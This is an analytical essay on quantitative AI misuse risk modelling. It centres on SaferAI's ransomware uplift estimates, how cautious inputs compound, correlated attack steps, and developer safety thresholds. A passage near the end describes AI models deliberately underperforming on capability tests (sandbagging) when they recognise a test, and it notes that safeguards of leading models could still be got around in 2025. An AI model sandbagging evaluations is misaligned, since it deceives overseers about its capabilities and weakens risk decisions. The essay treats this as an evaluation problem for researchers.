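Estimates of the damage people might do with AI systems also multiply uncertain quantities. An analyst estimating the cost of ransomware multiplies the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each one makes, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. Setting all four high makes the product too high, as it does in a risk estimate for a contaminated well. But the inputs behave differently, because some are probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and one capable AI model may raise them all together.

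### SaferAI's chain of estimates

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a detailed example in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the formula

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
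2. Break each attack into the steps an attacker must complete. The chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, each estimated as if the previous step had succeeded.
3. Estimate every input for attackers who make no significant use of AI, from incident records and expert review.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to measure how capable an AI model is.
5. Ask experts what each input would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder.
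6. Fit a distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation.

The difference between the estimates with and without AI is the uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success or scale of attack from using an AI system.

For each input, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Because experts aren't asked for cautious values, the method adds no deliberate margin at each step. An official can instead set the level of caution by choosing a percentile of the final distribution.

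*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift for one kind, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity professionals. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with those of the human experts.

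In that scenario, a group of about ten criminals exploits a flaw in a company's internet-facing software, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. Without AI, the best guesses are 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success, which multiply to $102 million a year. The 6.4% is itself the product of uncertain probabilities for nine steps.

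### What the cyber models found

The estimates for "state of the art" AI describe the models of October 2025. At that time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and an OpenAI coding agent running the o3 model solved 12.5% of BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Models have improved a great deal since. The researchers also made estimates for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

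With late-2025 AI, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall is an artefact, because they often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, and losing the high end of a skewed range lowers its mean.

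The simulated experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies had a very wide spread.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile of annual damage | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Hypothetical model that solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For late-2025 AI, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. Human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The estimates for the eight scenarios that no human expert assessed may therefore understate the uplift.

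Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### Setting every input high

Multiplying the inputs' 95th percentiles together, which SaferAI did not do, shows what combining worst cases would give. The table uses the simulated experts' inputs for late-2025 AI. Damage per success is the recovery cost plus the ransom multiplied by the chance that the victim pays it.

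| Input | Most likely value | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 | 58 | 4.8 |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 | 588 | 2.7 |
| Chance of success (nine steps multiplied) | 11% | 51% | 4.7 |
| Damage per success | $0.9 million | $2.6 million | 2.8 |
| **Annual damage** | **$258 million** | **$45 billion** | **173** |

The $45 billion estimate is about 26 times the simulated 95th percentile of $1.7 billion. If the simulated damage is roughly lognormal, the estimate has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being too low. That is close to the chance when five equally uncertain inputs are each set at their 95th percentile and multiplied. Cautious assumptions about an AI threat can therefore compound as strongly as those in a chemical assessment.

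Incident records can show that an estimate this extreme is too high. With the inputs for attackers who don't use AI, multiplying the 95th percentiles implies 213 successful attacks per group per year, whereas Murray and colleagues inferred about 35 from criminal cases and victim counts. Ransoms in this one narrow scenario would total $3.4 billion a year, more than four times the $813 million they cite for all ransomware payments worldwide in 2024.

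The product overstates the risk so much partly because some of the inputs can't plausibly be high together. The researchers derived one of their figures for attempts by dividing the number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of 10%. If the true rate is 20%, half as many attempts would explain the same record. Combining a high success rate with a high number of attempts therefore contradicts the evidence behind both. A chemical assessment makes a similar mistake when it combines the amount an adult eats with a child's body weight.

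One of SaferAI's own inputs also compounds cautious assumptions. To estimate the 95th percentile for the number of groups, SaferAI started with 700 ransomware operators and multiplied by high values for the share skilled enough, the share attacking small companies and the share that both steal and encrypt data. This gave 40 groups, compared with a best guess of 10. If each high share was a 95th percentile and the three were independent, the true 95th percentile would be about 23. SaferAI also multiplied low values to get the 5th percentile, so the range is probably too wide at both ends. A Monte Carlo simulation can't correct this, because the range is one of its inputs.

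Multiplying the most likely values can also produce a high estimate, even though nobody chose those values to be cautious. The nine steps' most likely chances multiply to 11%, not far below the simulated 95th percentile of 15%. Several steps have a long tail of low values. For getting malicious code to run on the victim's computers, the most likely chance is 61% and the 95th percentile is 92%, but the 5th percentile is only 10%. One low value is enough to make the whole attack unlikely to succeed, and with nine steps there are many opportunities for one.

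### Probabilities cannot exceed one

An estimate of cancer potency can be ten or a thousand times too high, but a probability cannot exceed 100%, so cautious assumptions inflate it less when it is already high. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. All five succeed about 3% of the time. If a cautious analyst raises each chance to 80%, the result is 33%, about ten times higher. But if AI has already made each step 90% likely to succeed, the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time. Raising each step to 99% then increases the attack's chance of success by a factor of 1.6, and assuming certain success at every step increases it by a factor of 1.7.

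SaferAI's ransomware estimates follow this pattern. Replacing the most likely chances of the nine steps with their 95th percentiles raises the chance of success 6.7-fold for attackers without AI, 4.7-fold with late-2025 AI and 3.7-fold with the hypothetical model that solves both benchmarks. (The first of these ratios comes from the researchers' own baseline and the other two from the simulated experts, so they are not perfectly comparable.)

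As the steps approach their ceiling, the other inputs account for more of the growth in damage. The table shows how much each input's most likely value rises.

| Input | From no AI to late-2025 AI | From late-2025 AI to solving both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per group | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Chance of success | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Damage per success | 1.1 times | 1.04 times |
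| **All four multiplied** | **2.5 times** | **2.3 times** |

The chance of success contributes most of the increase in the first column, and the number of groups contributes most of it in the second. An analyst worried about compounding should therefore examine most closely the estimates of how many people will attack and how often, particularly for very capable AI. Human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

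This pattern comes from one scenario and doesn't hold in all of them. When Murray and colleagues divided the uplift among the four inputs in all nine scenarios, using means instead of most likely values, no input was consistently the largest contributor. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest, partly because the simulated experts predicted that more attacks would attract the police.

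The ceiling also does little to limit compounding when an attack is very difficult. If a plot has ten steps, each with a 30% chance of success, it succeeds about 6 times in a million. Doubling each chance to 60% raises that to about 6 in 1,000, a thousandfold increase, even though no single step looks exaggerated. A biological attack by an unskilled person might be like this, so cautious assumptions could inflate an estimate of its risk far more than they would a ransomware estimate.

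### One AI model can raise every step

Chemical assessors can often treat their inputs as independent. How much water someone drinks, for example, is unrelated to how potent a solvent is. AI uplift is different because the same AI model may help with every step of an attack. If the model is better than expected at finding software flaws, it is probably also better than expected at writing the code to exploit them.

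Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be strong or weak at hacking, and an attack takes five steps. Each step has an 80% chance of success with a strong model and a 20% chance with a weak one. The average for each step is 50%, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets a 3% chance that the attack succeeds. The true average is 16%, because the attack works 33% of the time with a strong model and almost never with a weak one. A cautious analyst who assumes the model is strong gets 33%, which is twice the true average, not ten times as it would seem if the steps were treated as independent. This smaller gap is consistent with the formula for correlated inputs. The 3% estimate, which seemed neutral, is five times too low.

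SaferAI's method deals with part of this problem. Experts estimate each step for an AI model of a stated ability, assuming the previous step has succeeded. Each run of the simulation takes all its inputs from one expert, so that person's high estimates are used together.

The method leaves out other links between its inputs. Murray and colleagues point out that more people will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, but their model doesn't include this. Suppose there is an even chance of facing 10 attackers who each succeed 2% of the time or 40 who each succeed 10% of the time. The expected number of successes is 2.1, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives 1.5. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook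 such dependencies.

Defenders' reactions could lower the risk. If attacks become more frequent and more costly for victims, companies will patch their software faster and keep better backups. SaferAI's cyber models hold defences constant, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This assumption is cautious, and it becomes harder to justify the further into the future the estimate extends.

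### Routes and disasters left out

An attacker who can't get in one way may try another. Suppose there are 20 independent routes to the same harm, each made up of five steps with a 50% chance of success. Each route works only 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰ = 47%

Suppose an AI threat can cause harm by several independent routes, each with five steps, and each step has a 50% chance of success. A single route then succeeds about 3% of the time. An analyst who models only one route and cautiously sets every step at 80% gets 33%. With thirteen or more routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than 33%, so the analyst's estimate is too low despite the cautious assumptions.

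This example assumes that the attacker can try every route and that the routes fail for unrelated reasons. If all 20 depend on one step that the attacker can't complete, the extra routes don't raise the chance of success. Some attempts also alert the defender or use up the attacker's only opportunity. SaferAI's method distinguishes alternatives an attacker can try together from those where choosing one rules out the rest.

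The method usually allows for unknown routes with a "leak" term, which adds some chance of success from outside the model. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they haven't included every path. They also describe a trade-off between detail and completeness. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network can allow for methods that nobody has listed. Dividing the question into specific methods makes each part easier to answer but excludes any method missing from the list.

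Leaving out extreme events may matter even more than leaving out routes. The method gives each quantity a distribution with a fixed maximum, and experts are poor at estimating the size and likelihood of extreme events. If one successful ransomware attack in 1,000 spread out of control and caused $1 billion of damage, that alone would add $1 million to the average damage per success, more than doubling SaferAI's figure of $0.8 million. Murray and colleagues warn that their estimates are probably too low where damage has a long tail, and recommend modelling extreme events separately.

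They list new AI-enabled attacks among the events that their choice of scenarios might miss. A computer worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, would be one such attack, and none of the nine scenarios is about one. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) asked a small group of experts about worms. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

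That is about as much as the $45 billion from multiplying all the cautious ransomware inputs together. The comparison is rough, since one figure covers a narrow kind of ransomware attack and the other covers worms worldwide, but it shows that leaving out one scenario can matter as much as exaggerating every input in another. Omitted hazards were also a problem in the chemical debate, but an untested chemical's toxicity doesn't change, whereas a new AI model can make a new kind of attack possible.

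### Caution in developers' safety frameworks

Most AI developers manage these risks without estimating damage. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which an AI model needs stronger safeguards. According to an industry report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every Forum member has published a framework that covers advanced cyber threats.

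A threshold of this kind uses capability as a stand-in for harm. That is cautious if few people would misuse the AI model or if their attacks would fail anyway. The worm experts expected a widely available capability to roughly triple the chance of a $10 billion attack, which would still be far from certain. But crossing a threshold needn't imply that harm will follow. The Frontier Model Forum describes the cyber thresholds as points where an AI model may need further assessment or better safeguards, so it is reasonable for them to be cautious, like the first tier of a chemical assessment.

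Developers may also keep a margin below the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy an AI model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This margin can add to other cautious assumptions. Suppose an AI model becomes dangerous when it solves 80% of a benchmark, but a developer sets the threshold at 70%, requires a 10-point margin below it, and tests with expert prompting and tools that add another 10 points to the score. An AI model that solves 50% in ordinary use would need stronger safeguards.

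In this example, the margins add up instead of multiplying, and one of them may not be excessive. If determined attackers can prompt an AI model as skilfully as the developer's testers, the higher score is the accurate one.

Margins also shrink quickly as AI improves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%, so a 30-point margin would have disappeared in about eight months.

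Anthropic substantially revised its policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has main sections on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, with provisions for external review, and moves its notes on the old safety levels to an appendix.

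The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to go beyond capability testing and model systemic risks, as Touzet and colleagues note, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A risk model can express a threshold in terms of harm, as US aviation rules do by requiring that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Estimating harm from capability lets other people see how much caution the estimate contains, though it doesn't remove that caution.

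SaferAI's own estimates include the cautious assumption that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI model, either because its safeguards fail or because the attacker has a modified copy of a model that anyone can download. If only a quarter of attackers could get such access, the uplift would be roughly a quarter as large. Murray and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that people could still get around the safeguards of leading AI models in 2025. They suggest adding the probability of access as another factor once safeguards improve.

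Testing can also underestimate what an AI model can do. Testers may not find the prompts or tools that bring out its full ability, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognises a test could do this. Either failure would lower every estimate that depends on the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that testers have missed abilities that make the true risk ten times the estimate. The expected risk is then 2.8 times the estimate (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10). Murray and colleagues expect that this probability would outweigh every other input if they added it to their models.

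Because the same error affects every step and every scenario, cautious values for individual steps protect poorly against it. They might happen to raise the estimate enough, but a developer who wants protection from missed abilities would do better to test more thoroughly or add one explicit allowance.

Excessive caution about AI has drawbacks too. The ability to find software flaws helps the people who fix them as well as attackers. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies must weigh these benefits to defenders when they manage cyber risks. If an exaggerated risk estimate keeps an AI model from defenders while attackers use a comparable one, the caution could increase the damage it was meant to prevent.

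### Trials, forecasts and records

The most direct way to measure uplift is a trial in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Such a trial can replace an expert's guess about one step, but it can't provide every estimate in the chain. Murray and colleagues note that trials are expensive, that they cover only existing AI models, and that nobody can run a realistic one on state hackers attacking an espionage target. A trial also doesn't show how many people will try an attack or how much damage they will do, which are the inputs with no upper limit.

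The meaning of a trial result depends on the baseline. In a study that Murray and colleagues describe, Righetti considered a scenario in which AI raised the share of science students able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The number of capable students would grow sixfold if 2% could already do it, but only 1.2-fold if 50% could. Reporting the sixfold increase without the 2% baseline makes the finding sound more alarming than it is, while reporting only the 10 points may make it sound less alarming than it is.

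The historical record can also limit estimates of the baseline risk. Suppose nobody has carried out a certain kind of biological attack in 30 years. If the chance had been 10% each year, a gap that long would occur only about 4% of the time. Cautious assumptions that together implied a 30% annual chance without AI would therefore be almost certainly wrong. But the record can't limit estimates of the risk after AI improves in the same way, and that is the risk in dispute.

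Cyberattacks happen every day, so SaferAI hopes to test its cyberattack models against new data. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before uplift trials and then compare them with the results. One of their models predicts that each ransomware group will make substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, an increase large enough for security companies to notice. Murray and colleagues warn that a match between prediction and data would be hard to interpret, because AI and the pattern of attacks are both changing quickly.

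The checks on their experts have been small so far. In one, the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring about the estimates for single steps, but it doesn't test whether multiplying them gives the right overall probability.
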